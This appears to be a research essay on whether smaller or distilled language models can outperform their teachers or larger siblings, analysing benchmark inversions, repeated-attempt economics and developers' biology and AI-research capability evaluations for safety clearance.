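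Several later results support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised its pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

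*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model has produced, so a model that never produces a right answer has nothing to learn from. In practice the limit is less strict, because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, and training can begin with easier problems until right answers to harder ones start to appear. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such a curriculum can take a model beyond its starting abilities.

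Other replies found that the timing of reinforcement learning matters. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a very large model without instruction training. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing, so the model came to solve more problems before it became more reliable at them. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) trained models that had not yet finished learning from ordinary text, and found gains in both pass@1 and pass@32. The pass@32 gains are weaker evidence of new abilities than the Ring-Zero result, because 32 attempts may be too few for the original model to catch up. When the models had first studied worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only made them more reliable.

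Reinforcement learning probably mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, at least in short runs on models that have already seen many solutions, but it can extend what a model solves when training starts earlier or lasts longer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found a modest but real gain in reasoning from sustained training. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs, or training in which a model acts over many steps, would change their result. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence on both sides comes from mathematics and coding. There is little evidence about the long tasks with tools that matter most for cyberattacks.

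### What this means for dangerous skills

A teacher's abilities don't limit its student's, whether or not reinforcement learning adds new ones. If it adds none, the student is still limited only by what it could do before that training, which may include skills the teacher lacks. A student with different training data might occasionally write a working exploit that its teacher would almost never find, and rewards could turn that occasional success into a regular one.

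If rewards only improve reliability, testers can learn a lot about a student's future abilities by giving it hundreds of attempts at a task before reinforcement learning. This works best where success is easy to check. But greater reliability can itself make a model dangerous, so a student could cross a capability threshold without learning to solve any new problems. A model that succeeds 2% of the time needs 50 attempts on average, and one that succeeds 90% of the time needs about one. This difference matters little to someone who can test exploits automatically on a private copy of the target software, but it matters a great deal in a laboratory, where an attempt may take weeks, or in an intrusion where one failure alerts the defenders.

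If rewards can add abilities, testing the teacher or an earlier version of the student can't establish an upper limit on the final student's abilities, even with many attempts. The developer then has to test the student after its last round of training, and again after any further training.

The experiments in which students passed their teachers used mathematics and code because programs can mark thousands of answers quickly. None measured hazardous tasks, but programs can also check some dangerous skills, such as whether an exploit works or whether a change makes an AI model train faster. Checking advice on growing a virus may require an experiment or a scarce expert. Rewards are therefore more likely to carry a student past its teacher in cybersecurity and AI research than in practical laboratory biology, although a developer with good automated tests of biological knowledge could use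 those as rewards too.

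## Small reasoning models that beat larger siblings at mathematics and coding

Researchers have seen student models outperform known teachers mostly in mathematics and coding, and smaller commercial models have outperformed larger siblings in the same two fields. Developers rarely say which model taught which, so the commercial cases provide little evidence about whether distillation itself limits a student's capabilities. They are still relevant to whether a safety finding about a flagship also covers its smaller siblings, a question developers face at every release.

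### Inversions and near misses since January 2025

The table below uses several standard tests. AIME and USAMO are American school mathematics competitions. AIME problems have short numerical answers, while USAMO problems require full proofs. Codeforces is a programming-contest site that gives competitors ratings similar to those in chess. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and SWE-bench Pro is a harder version. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks done on the command line. CursorBench uses coding tasks collected by the company Cursor, and DeepSWE covers long software engineering tasks.

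| Smaller / larger model | Released | Test | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini / o1 | Jan 2025 / Dec 2024 | SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini at high effort | 49.3% | 48.9% |
| o4-mini / o3 | both Apr 2025 | AIME 2025, high effort, with Python | 99.5% | 98.4% |
| o4-mini / o3 | both Apr 2025 | Codeforces, high effort | 2719 | 2706 |
| o4-mini / o3 | both Apr 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, high effort | 68.1% | 69.1% |
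| Gemini 3 Flash / Gemini 3 Pro | Dec 2025 / Nov 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 78% | below 78% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash / Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 / Feb 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 76.2% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash / Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 / Feb 2026 | SWE-bench Pro, single attempt | 55.1% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 / Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 / earlier | CursorBench, in Cursor's own agent | 61.2% | 63.8% |
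| Claude Sonnet 5 / Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 / earlier | USAMO 2026, Sonnet 5 at high effort | 79.5% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra / GPT-5.6 Sol | both July 2026 | DeepSWE | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra / GPT-5.6 Sol | both July 2026 | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 84.9% | 89% |

These scores come from the developers' own pages, except those for o3-mini (from The Decoder) and o1 (from Wikipedia), and the coding scores for o4-mini and o3 (from the newsletter The Pulse).

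At its release, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini, which lets users set reasoning effort to low, medium or high, matched o1 on AIME and Codeforces at medium effort and passed it on AIME at high effort. According to *Reasoning in High Gear*, its leads in mathematics, science and coding were between 1 and 4 percentage points, and it did much worse on general knowledge. The lead on SWE-bench Verified was about two of the 477 tasks OpenAI ran.

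In its system card for o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) rated the model Medium for autonomy, on a scale from Low to Critical, because it was better at coding and research engineering. None of OpenAI's earlier models, including o1, had reached Medium in that category. A Medium rating did not prevent release, but a developer that assumed o3-mini was no riskier than o1 would have rated its autonomy risk too low.

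In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, both since withdrawn from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) described o4-mini as a smaller model optimised for fast, cheap reasoning, and called it the best model the company had benchmarked on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The smaller model scored slightly higher than o3 on AIME and Codeforces and slightly lower on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI named no teacher for o4-mini or o3-mini.

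### Gemini 3 Flash and the word "less capable"

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro have the clearest documented link of any pair in the table. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes Flash as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the Pro card for its architecture and training data. Google did not explain how it made Flash from Pro. Distillation is a natural guess, but Flash could share Pro's design and data without having been trained on Pro's outputs.

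Google released Gemini 3 Flash a month after Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* reports that Flash outperformed Pro at agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs by itself. According to 9to5Google (2025), Flash also outperformed Pro on MMMU Pro, which combines images and text, and on Toolathlon and MCP Atlas, which test how well a model uses software tools.

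In the model card, however, Google DeepMind called Flash "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro" and used this as a reason to rely on Pro's dangerous-capability results. Pro had not reached any critical capability level, Google's term for a capability threshold, so Google judged Flash unlikely to reach one either.

Both of Google's claims can be true if "less capable" refers to an average. But clearing Flash in every domain requires it to be no more capable than Pro in each one, and coding skill contributes to both hacking and AI research. Flash's narrow lead on one coding benchmark doesn't suggest that it was close to a threshold, but it does mean that the overall ranking wasn't enough to clear it. Google's conclusion depended on how far below the thresholds Pro was.

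Google's argument for a later model was better. In September 2026 it cleared Gemini 3.8 Flash based on results for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had tested directly. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, its assessments had found no material increase in performance in the domains that its safety framework covers. Google was comparing two similar models on the relevant skills, whereas its argument for Gemini 3 Flash had used a general ranking.

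### Families that kept their order

OpenAI released all three GPT-5.6 models on the same day, and the flagship, Sol, led in all of OpenAI's main mathematics and coding comparisons. On DeepSWE, Sol scored 72.7%, Terra 69.6% and Luna 67.2%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they scored 88.8%, 87.4% and 84.7%, respectively. The gaps were wider in mathematics, where Luna trailed Sol by about 10 points on the first three tiers of FrontierMath and by more than twice that on the fourth.

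Even this family had a small inversion between its two cheaper models on BenchCAD, which asks a model to write programs that draw machine parts. OpenAI reported 63.1% for Luna and 62.3% for Terra, but with a Python tool, Terra led by 78.2% to 73.9%. Luna's lead was less than a point and reversed when the tools changed, so it is a poor basis for ranking either model above the other.

Sonnet 5 also scored lower than Anthropic's larger models. On ProgramBench, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and must rebuild the source code over five long sessions. Anthropic reported scores of 76–86% for Sonnet 5, 80–90% for Opus 4.8 and 84–93% for Mythos 5. The gap was much larger on the USAMO, where Sonnet 5 scored 79.5% and Mythos 5 scored 99.8%.

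Some of the USAMO gap may come from the token budget. Anthropic capped each attempt at 300,000 tokens and ran Sonnet 5 at high effort because higher settings sometimes exceeded the cap. Still, as in the GPT-5.6 family, the smaller model is a few points behind in everyday software work and far behind in difficult mathematics. This fits the narrower hypothesis that small models come closest to larger ones on familiar kinds of problems.

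Published scores for the GPT-6 generation mostly compare one flagship with the previous one. The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, against 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against Sol's 37.3%. The closest a smaller model comes to beating a larger one in these scores is GPT-6.1 Terra's tie with Astra on Agents' Last Exam. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a smaller GPT-6 model with a perfect score would lead Astra by only 2.4 points.

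The Gemini 4 generation has no comparison like the one between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its releases, lists Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) but no Gemini 4 Flash.

### Newer small models against older large ones

In several of these cases, the small model was newer than the large one it beat. o3-mini beat o1 in early 2025, but o3, the larger model in o3-mini's generation, came out eleven weeks after o3-mini and scored 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified, about 20 points higher. o3-mini's win over o1 is therefore better evidence of how fast OpenAI's training was improving than of how small models compare with large ones trained the same way.

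OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day, but the number in o4-mini's name suggests that it came from a later round of development, and OpenAI did not release a larger o4 with it. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro make a fairer comparison because they have the same generation number and Flash came out only a month after Pro, though a month is long enough for some improvement in training.

Google's release schedule in 2026 made it almost unavoidable that newer small models would match or beat older large ones. Its index lists new models in the cheaper Flash line numbered 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 between May and September, but no new Pro model after 3.1 Pro in February. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores of 58.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, 70.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 76.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. By July, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from a still cheaper line,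 had matched 3.1 Pro's 54.2% on SWE-bench Pro.

In OpenAI's naming system for GPT-5.6 models, the number gives the generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are tiers that can advance "on their own cadence", according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The newest Terra could therefore belong to a later generation than the newest Sol.

The following comparison sets the two cheaper GPT-5.6 models beside GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released eleven weeks before them.

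| Test | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 63.4% | 62.7% | 59.4% |
| DeepSWE | 69.6% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.4% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 84.9% | 78.6% | 85.3% |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 68.3% | 58.5% | 72.5% |

Terra beat the older model on all three coding tests. Luna beat it on two, one of them by only 0.2 points. Neither beat it in mathematics. Eleven weeks of progress made up for a smaller model's disadvantage in ordinary coding but not in the hardest mathematics.

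The age difference confounds any test of whether distillation limits a student, because a newer model may have better data or longer reinforcement learning. But whatever the reason for Terra's lead, a developer could not simply reuse an old finding that GPT-5.5 lacked some dangerous coding skill as evidence that Terra lacks it too.

Developers also train models for different purposes. OpenAI optimised o3-mini for science, mathematics and coding, and still recommended o1 as the broader model for general knowledge. A small model whose later training is mostly in one field can outperform a larger generalist in that field. The fields a developer emphasises are therefore important when assessing dangerous capabilities, and a model built for programming deserves particular attention in cybersecurity.

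### How much of a small lead is measurement

On AIME 2025, o4-mini beat o3 by 1.1 percentage points. The year's two papers had 30 problems in total, so the gap was a third of a problem on average. When OpenAI took the most common of eight answers, both models scored 100%, so the test had become too easy to show which model was better at mathematics.

o4-mini's lead on Codeforces is just as slim. Under the usual rating formula, a 13-point lead means the higher-rated player should win about 52% of the time. OpenAI had also reported a rating of 2727 for the earlier version of o3 that it previewed in December 2024, above o4-mini's 2719, so the ranking depends on which version of o3 is compared.

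In software engineering, the program that connects a model to its tools can affect scores more than the choice of model. OpenAI measured o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified at 39% with the open-source program Agentless and at 61% with its internal tools. That 22-point difference is much larger than o3-mini's 0.4-point lead over o1. Settings can also favour one model. A longer limit on text length raised o4-mini's success rate by about 3% and o3's by less than 1%, so o3's lead would probably have been wider with a shorter limit.

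Comparing scores from different companies' tables is even riskier. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic reported 80.4% for Sonnet 5, and OpenAI listed Opus 4.8 at 78.9%. The 1.5-point gap, which puts the smaller Claude model ahead of the larger one, could easily come from a difference in testing programs. Anthropic used one called mini-SWE-agent because Terminus-2, another common choice, ran out of time 2.7 times as often at Sonnet 5's effort setting.

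The error bars that developers publish don't always cover this uncertainty. OpenAI calculated o3-mini's by resampling the model's attempts while keeping the tasks fixed. This accounts for luck on those tasks, but not for how the ranking might change with different ones. OpenAI noted that this method can understate the uncertainty when a test has few tasks.

Developers also choose which comparisons to feature. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* highlights two tests on which 3.5 Flash-Lite beat the older Gemini 3 Flash. It also reports that 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 54% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but compares this with an earlier Flash-Lite model's 31%. Google's May table had put Gemini 3 Flash at 58% on that test, so the cheaper 3.5 Flash-Lite seems to have been behind. Similarly, OpenAI compared o3-mini with o1 in mathematics but with the much weaker o1-mini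 in general knowledge.

A company selling a cheap model has a strong incentive to publish the tests on which it beats an expensive one, which makes such inversions look more common than they are. Other inversions could go unnoticed, because a developer whose safety case depends on a small model being weaker has less reason to look for domains where it is stronger.

There is good evidence that small models sometimes equal their larger siblings in coding and competition mathematics, but weaker evidence that they beat larger ones of the same generation by much. The model with the largest lead in the first table, 5.9 points on Terminal-Bench, is three months newer than the one it beat.

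### Thinking time

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better if it can write more of them. Users could change o3-mini's reasoning effort. At low effort it performed about as well as o1-mini on AIME, at medium effort about as well as o1, and at high effort better than o1. The weights were the same each time, so whether o3-mini was less capable than o1 depended on the effort setting.

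Extra thinking helps more on some tasks than on others. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score on Agents' Last Exam was only 1.7 points above its score at medium effort. The benefit was also small on Li's tests of factual recall. A different effort level is therefore most likely to change which of two siblings scores higher on problems that a model can solve by working through them.

Running both models at "high" effort doesn't give them equal budgets. The setting doesn't fix the number of tokens, and one model may write several times as many as the other. A fair test of whether the teacher limits the distilled model would therefore plot both models' scores against tokens and against cost, because one score per model can't show whether the curves cross.

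### Repeated attempts at the same cost

A small model also costs less to run, so the same budget covers more attempts. The earlier formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, assumes that attempts are independent, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k.

A weaker model can offer a better chance of success for the same money. If a flagship succeeds 40% of the time and a small model succeeds 10% of the time at a tenth of the price, a user can run the small model ten times for the price of one flagship attempt. The chance that at least one of those ten runs succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

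More generally, if a flagship attempt costs as much as r attempts by the small model, the small model is ahead at equal cost when

(1 − p_small)^r < 1 − p_flagship

The comparison depends heavily on the price ratio. OpenAI charged five times as much per token for Sol as for Luna. With the same success rates of 40% for the large model and 10% for the small one, five attempts by the small model would produce at least one success 41% of the time, about the same as one attempt by the large model. Tessl (2025) puts Gemini 3 Pro's price at about four times that of Gemini 3 Flash, and four attempts would produce at least one success only 34% of the time. These comparisons assume that both models use the same number of tokens per attempt. If the small model uses twice as many tokens, its price advantage is halved.

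The calculation also holds only if someone can recognise a success. A programmer with a good set of tests can run ten candidate programs and keep the one that passes. If one of ten answers is right but nobody can test them, picking at random brings the chance of success back down to 10%. A majority vote helps only if the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, because a model that misunderstands a problem once will often misunderstand it again. In the extreme case, every attempt has the same outcome as the first, and ten attempts are no better than one. In a milder and more realistic case, the small model fails every time on a fifth of the tasks and succeeds one time in eight on each of the others. Its average success rate is still 10%, but its results at equal cost are quite different.

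| Budget, in flagship attempts | Small model, all tasks equally hard | Small model, a fifth of tasks out of reach | Flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 59% | 40% |
| 2 | 88% | 74% | 64% |
| 4 | 99% | 80% | 87% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 99% |

If all tasks are equally hard, the small model leads at every budget, although both models end up close to 100%. If the small model can't solve some of the tasks, its score stops rising at 80%, and the flagship overtakes it once the budget allows about four flagship attempts. Unlike real flagships, the one in this example can eventually solve every task, but the result is the same whenever the flagship can solve more of the tasks than the small model.

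The flagship also leads when both models get the same number of attempts, regardless of cost. With ten attempts each, the flagship succeeds 99% of the time and the small model 65%. A small model's cheap attempts therefore help most when the user has little money and can check answers reliably. A well-funded group would do better with the flagship on problems that the small model rarely or never solves.

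OpenAI's results for Sol show how far real performance can be from the formula. Its ultra setting, which runs four copies of Sol in parallel, raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 88.8% to 91.9%. Four independent attempts with a perfect check would have succeeded 99.98% of the time if every task had been equally hard. The comparison is inexact because ultra coordinates its agents instead of choosing the best of four separate attempts. Even so, the modest gain suggests that most of the remaining failures were on tasks that Sol seldom solves however often it tries.

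Testers can't calculate a small model's pass@100 from its average score alone. A model that averages 10% might solve every task occasionally, or it might always solve a tenth of the tasks and never solve the rest. Testers have to run the attempts for both models being compared, because either can overtake the other as the number of attempts grows. Yue and colleagues found models that led on the first attempt but fell behind when each model had hundreds of attempts.

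### When a model's results stand in for its "pro" mode

Developers also sell settings that give a model much more computing power per question, such as OpenAI's "pro" versions. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with extra reasoning run in parallel. In the notation introduced earlier, this increases the budget b in C(d, b).

According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro. This uses a weaker configuration's results to clear a stronger one, the reverse of clearing a small model with a flagship's results. If Pro is indeed stronger, GPT-5.5's results may understate its capabilities. Clearing Pro this way works only if its extra computing power adds less capability than the gap between GPT-5.5 and the capability threshold.

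OpenAI tests the pro version separately when it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. The 2025 GPT-5 system card gives an example. OpenAI ran its biology evaluations on gpt-5-thinking-pro as well as gpt-5-thinking, because the ordinary model was near the High threshold in biology and parallel computing can raise scores on some tests.

Testing pro mode when a model scores near a threshold is a sensible rule. In the earlier hypothetical case, a flagship scored 50 in cybersecurity against a threshold of 52, so a gain of 3 points, like the one ultra gave Sol on Terminal-Bench, would take it over the threshold. If the flagship had scored 20, the same gain would not matter. But the rule requires a good estimate of how much the setting adds in each domain, and the gain on one benchmark is a poor guide to the gain on another. Ultra added 3.1 points on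 Terminal-Bench and 1.8 on BrowseComp.

In June 2025, OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, without its own system card. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objected that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He thought OpenAI could reasonably skip a full assessment if the results would have been similar, but should then say so. The objection applies more widely, since an attacker can use a model's tools, choose its effort setting and make as many attempts as they can afford.

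Smaller siblings can have these settings too. The model comparison site LM Market Cap reports that all three GPT-5.6 tiers have a pro variant at the same price per token. With one agent each, Terra trailed Sol by only 1.4 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. If Terra gained as much from parallel work as Sol did, it would score 90.5%, above Sol working alone but below Sol in ultra mode. The teacher bound would still hold at equal computing budgets. But a clearance based on single-agent tests of Sol would not cover Terra with a larger budget, so testers have to give the flagship at least as much computing power as users can give its smaller siblings.

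## Biology and AI-research tests of smaller models

Coding and mathematics scores measure dangerous capabilities only indirectly. Anthropic and OpenAI also test their smaller models on biology and AI-research tasks designed to measure those capabilities. On these tests, a smaller model quite often outscores a larger one from the same developer, but the larger model is usually a mid-ranking or older one. The few wins over a developer's best model are narrow or hard to interpret.

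### Claude Sonnet 5 in biology

SecureBio's virology test presents laboratory problems, some with images, and test-takers identify which of several statements about them are true. Anthropic reported a score of 0.45 for Sonnet 5, compared with 0.47 for Opus 4.8, 0.50 for Opus 4.7 and 0.56 for Mythos 5. Expert virologists averaged 0.22. Sonnet 5 had the lowest score of the four models but still scored about twice the expert average, so a low rank within its family does not show that a model is harmless.

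Two longer virology tasks require a model to work through many connected steps, and Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Sonnet 5 passed that mark on the second task but scored 0.79 on the first, where Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 skipped small steps that the grading scheme rewards, and that limits on an outside database had disrupted a few attempts. It concluded that the lower score was not evidence of weaker ability. This is the cautious reading, and it also means that the 0.03 gap should not be used to rank Opus 4.7 above Sonnet 5.

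Another test measures whether a model can design DNA that evades the checks gene-synthesis companies run on orders. Sonnet 5 succeeded for 5 of 10 targets with at least one method, but Anthropic's "low concern" level requires success for all 10. Anthropic doubts that detailed differences between models on this test carry over to real-world success.

The remaining two biology tests come from Dyno Therapeutics and use unpublished data, so a model can't have memorised the answers. In the first, a model uses RNA sequences with measured scores to predict the scores of other sequences and to design new ones that should score highly. Sonnet 5's predictions were better than the 90th percentile of human participants but worse than those of the Opus and Mythos models. Its best designs fell short of the 75th percentile, and were about as good as those of Opus 4.7 but worse than those of its predecessor,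 Claude Sonnet 4.6. So Sonnet 5 is weak at RNA design, but not consistently weaker than larger models.

Anthropic also ran a version in which each model could read eight graded reports by Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, and try to improve on them. Sonnet 5 did better on every measure and performed about as well as Opus 4.8 under the same conditions. The reports were like training data from a stronger model, except that Sonnet 5 read them in its prompt instead of training on them. Part of the gain may have come from giving the models 24 hours instead of two and twice as many tokens. Even so, testing a small model on its own can underestimate what it could do for someone who also has a larger model's work.

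In the second Dyno test, models predict which of 1,000 modified protein shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly, under five conditions that differ in the tools and data available. Sonnet 5 beat both Opus models in most conditions. The exceptions came when models had to train their own predictor on public data, some of it from a different type of the virus. With some of these datasets, every model except Mythos 5 did much worse. Anthropic took this as evidence that Sonnet 5 lacks good scientific judgement when data may be misleading. This justifies ranking Sonnet 5 below Mythos 5, but not below the Opus models, whose scores also fell.

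### Claude Haiku 4.5 and Anthropic's explanation

Haiku 4.5's results were more unusual. Anthropic compared it mainly with Sonnet 4, a Level 2 model, but also with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, both at Level 3. The two long virology tasks each have two parts, sequence design and protocol design.

| Model | Task 1: sequence | Task 1: protocol | Task 1: overall | Task 2: sequence | Task 2: protocol | Task 2: overall |
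|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Sonnet 4 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 | – | – | – |

The overall scores are close to the product of the scores for sequence design and protocol design, so a model that fails at either half gets a low overall score. Haiku 4.5's sharp drop on the second task came entirely from sequence design. In protocol design, it scored slightly higher than Sonnet 4 on both tasks and slightly higher than Opus 4.1 on the first.

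Anthropic discounted Haiku 4.5's high score on the first task because it was still well below the scores of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and because the model's failure on the second task suggested that it was "not robustly capable" at sequence design.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because Haiku 4.5's score of 0.76 on this task is closer to the 0.85 of Opus 4.1, a Level 3 model, than to the 0.60 of Sonnet 4, the Level 2 model that Anthropic used to justify its safeguards. The second reason is better, because a model that scores 0.87 on one design task and 0.19 on another is unreliable, and a person with little training would struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones. But a model can meet a threshold for serious harm without being good at everything, and Anthropic did not explain what went wrong on the second task. The low score is reassuring if Haiku 4.5 lacked the knowledge,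 but better elicitation might have raised it considerably if the model misused a tool or misread the instructions.

The DNA-screening test for Haiku 4.5 had five criteria. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 both got the maximum score on three of them, and on a fourth Haiku 4.5 scored 0.94 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.84. The fifth was the only one that models were still far from mastering, and on it Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.42. Anthropic acknowledged that Haiku 4.5's score was slightly higher than previous models' scores, and pointed out that most of the test was saturated and that Haiku 4.5 still didn't pass the fifth criterion reliably.

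Both points are correct, but if saturation means that four criteria can no longer separate the models, only the fifth can, and Haiku 4.5 came first on it. The test therefore does not support the idea that Haiku 4.5 is the weaker model. Its unreliability on the fifth criterion is the more useful point, because it concerns what Haiku 4.5 can do rather than where it ranks.

Anthropic based its decision to use Level 2 safeguards for Haiku 4.5 on the results as a whole. Haiku 4.5 was clearly behind Sonnet 4 on three of the five Level 3 biology tests and behind it on all of the harder Level 4 tests. Lower scores on most tests don't rule out a single dangerous strength, as the hypothetical student with the high cybersecurity score showed. But Haiku 4.5 was weaker in relevant areas, scoring 0.32 to Sonnet 4's 0.36 on virology questions and 0.69 to its 0.74 on questions about laboratory protocols.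 The decision was probably right, though the first virology task left less room for error than the overall verdict suggests.

For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic published the scores of whichever version of the model did best on most tests. For Sonnet 5, it later reported the highest score any version got on each test, which is more likely to reveal an isolated strength.

### The GPT-5.6 family in biology

OpenAI uses four tests of practical laboratory knowledge to judge whether a model reaches its High threshold in biology. For each test, OpenAI set a mark based on human experts' performance and named the GPT-5.6 model that scored highest.

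| Test | Type of answer | Expert-based mark | Best GPT-5.6 score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Choosing true statements | 31% | 55.5% | Sol |
| ProtocolQA | Written | 54% | 43.5% | Sol |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple choice | 80% | 84.1% | Terra |
| TroubleshootingBench | Written | 36.4% | 48.0% | Sol |

Sol led on three of the four tests. Terra led on the fourth, a set of 60 questions that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, about things people usually learn only by working in the field. A month later, in August 2026, OpenAI updated Sol and Luna for ChatGPT and reported that the new Luna scored 82.97% on the same questions, higher than the new Sol. Sol again led on ProtocolQA, with 44.14%.

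Two different small models have therefore beaten Sol on this test, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. Another possible explanation is the scoring rule. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that it doesn't underestimate a model that declines to help. Suppose two models each know the answers to 48 of the 60 questions, or 80%. The first answers everything and scores 80%. The second refuses ten questions, eight of which it could have answered correctly, and gets 40 of the other 50 right. Because its ten refusals also count as correct, it scores 50 out of 60, or 83%, even though it knows the answers to no more questions than the first.

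OpenAI notes that this adjustment raised GPT-5.4's score from 65% to 83.8%, a difference many times larger than any plausible gap between Sol and the smaller Terra and Luna. Testing helpful-only versions, which seldom refuse, would show whether Terra and Luna have more knowledge than Sol. Until then, their higher scores are poor evidence that they are more capable.

GPT-5.5, the previous flagship, outscored all three GPT-5.6 models on both the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI suggests that both tests may be saturated and that the differences may be noise. Saturation is plausible for the multiple-choice tacit-knowledge test, where models score 84%, but less so for TroubleshootingBench, where the best GPT-5.6 model gets only 48% of its written answers right. Alternatively, newer training may improve reasoning much faster than recall, as Li found with obscure facts.

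The three Critical-level tests, which OpenAI reported only for Sol, concern the design of proteins and DNA:

- On predicting how well virus shells assemble, Sol scored 0.529. OpenAI's mark is 0.600, and GPT-5.5 had scored 0.528.
- On picking out the one protein in five that binds to its target, Sol scored 7.6% in up to four attempts. The mark is 30%.
- On designing DNA that binds certain proteins more strongly than a free design program's output does, Sol succeeded 13.7% of the time. The mark is 90%.

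Sol's shell-assembly score alone would be a weak basis for ruling out the Critical level for Terra and Luna, because Sol came fairly close to the threshold and Sonnet 5 beat larger Claude models on a different shell-assembly test from the same company. But OpenAI explained in August that it decides by a majority of the three tests. To reach the Critical level on this evidence, Terra or Luna would have to beat Sol on shell assembly and also score about four times as high as Sol on protein binding or more than six times as high on DNA design. That is very unlikely, so OpenAI's conclusion about the smaller models is safer than it appears without their scores.

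### AI-research tests

Sonnet 5 beat Opus 4.7 on only one AI-research test, Novel Compiler. Anthropic compares some scores with the hours a skilled person would need to match them.

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Highest human-effort mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 285× | 372× | 431× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.80 | 4.78 | 4.51 | below 5.3 (40 hours) |
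| Speeding up language-model training | 26× | 51× | 70× | above 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Training a four-legged robot | 19.9 | 24.7 | 29.6 | above 12 (4 hours) |
| Novel Compiler, complex tests passed | 76.1% | 70.4% | 85.3% | 90% (40 hours) |

Sonnet 5 falls short of the 40-hour mark on all three tests that have one, while the larger models miss it only on Novel Compiler. This agrees with the ranking and is more reassuring than the ranking alone, because it means Sonnet 5 is behind by an amount that corresponds to some human work. The size of the gaps is harder to interpret. Sonnet 5 achieved 38% of Mythos 5's speedup in language-model training, but a speedup has no natural maximum, and nobody knows how much research ability separates a 26× speedup from a 70× one.

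Haiku 4.5, the smaller model, trailed Sonnet 4 in virology but roughly matched it in ordinary software engineering. On the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, Haiku 4.5 solved 36.6% and Sonnet 4 solved 36.7%, although Anthropic used 45 problems for one model and 42 for the other. Both scored below the 50% threshold for further assessment of autonomy.

A smaller model can receive a higher risk classification than a larger one. OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for autonomy, a level that the larger but older o1 had not reached.

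For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced its older self-improvement tests with more realistic ones. In one, a model works on 41 bugs that arose in OpenAI's own experiments and took its researchers hours or days to fix. In others, the model writes fast programs for OpenAI's hardware, shortens the training of a small language model, improves an existing open model within five hours, or enters machine-learning competitions.

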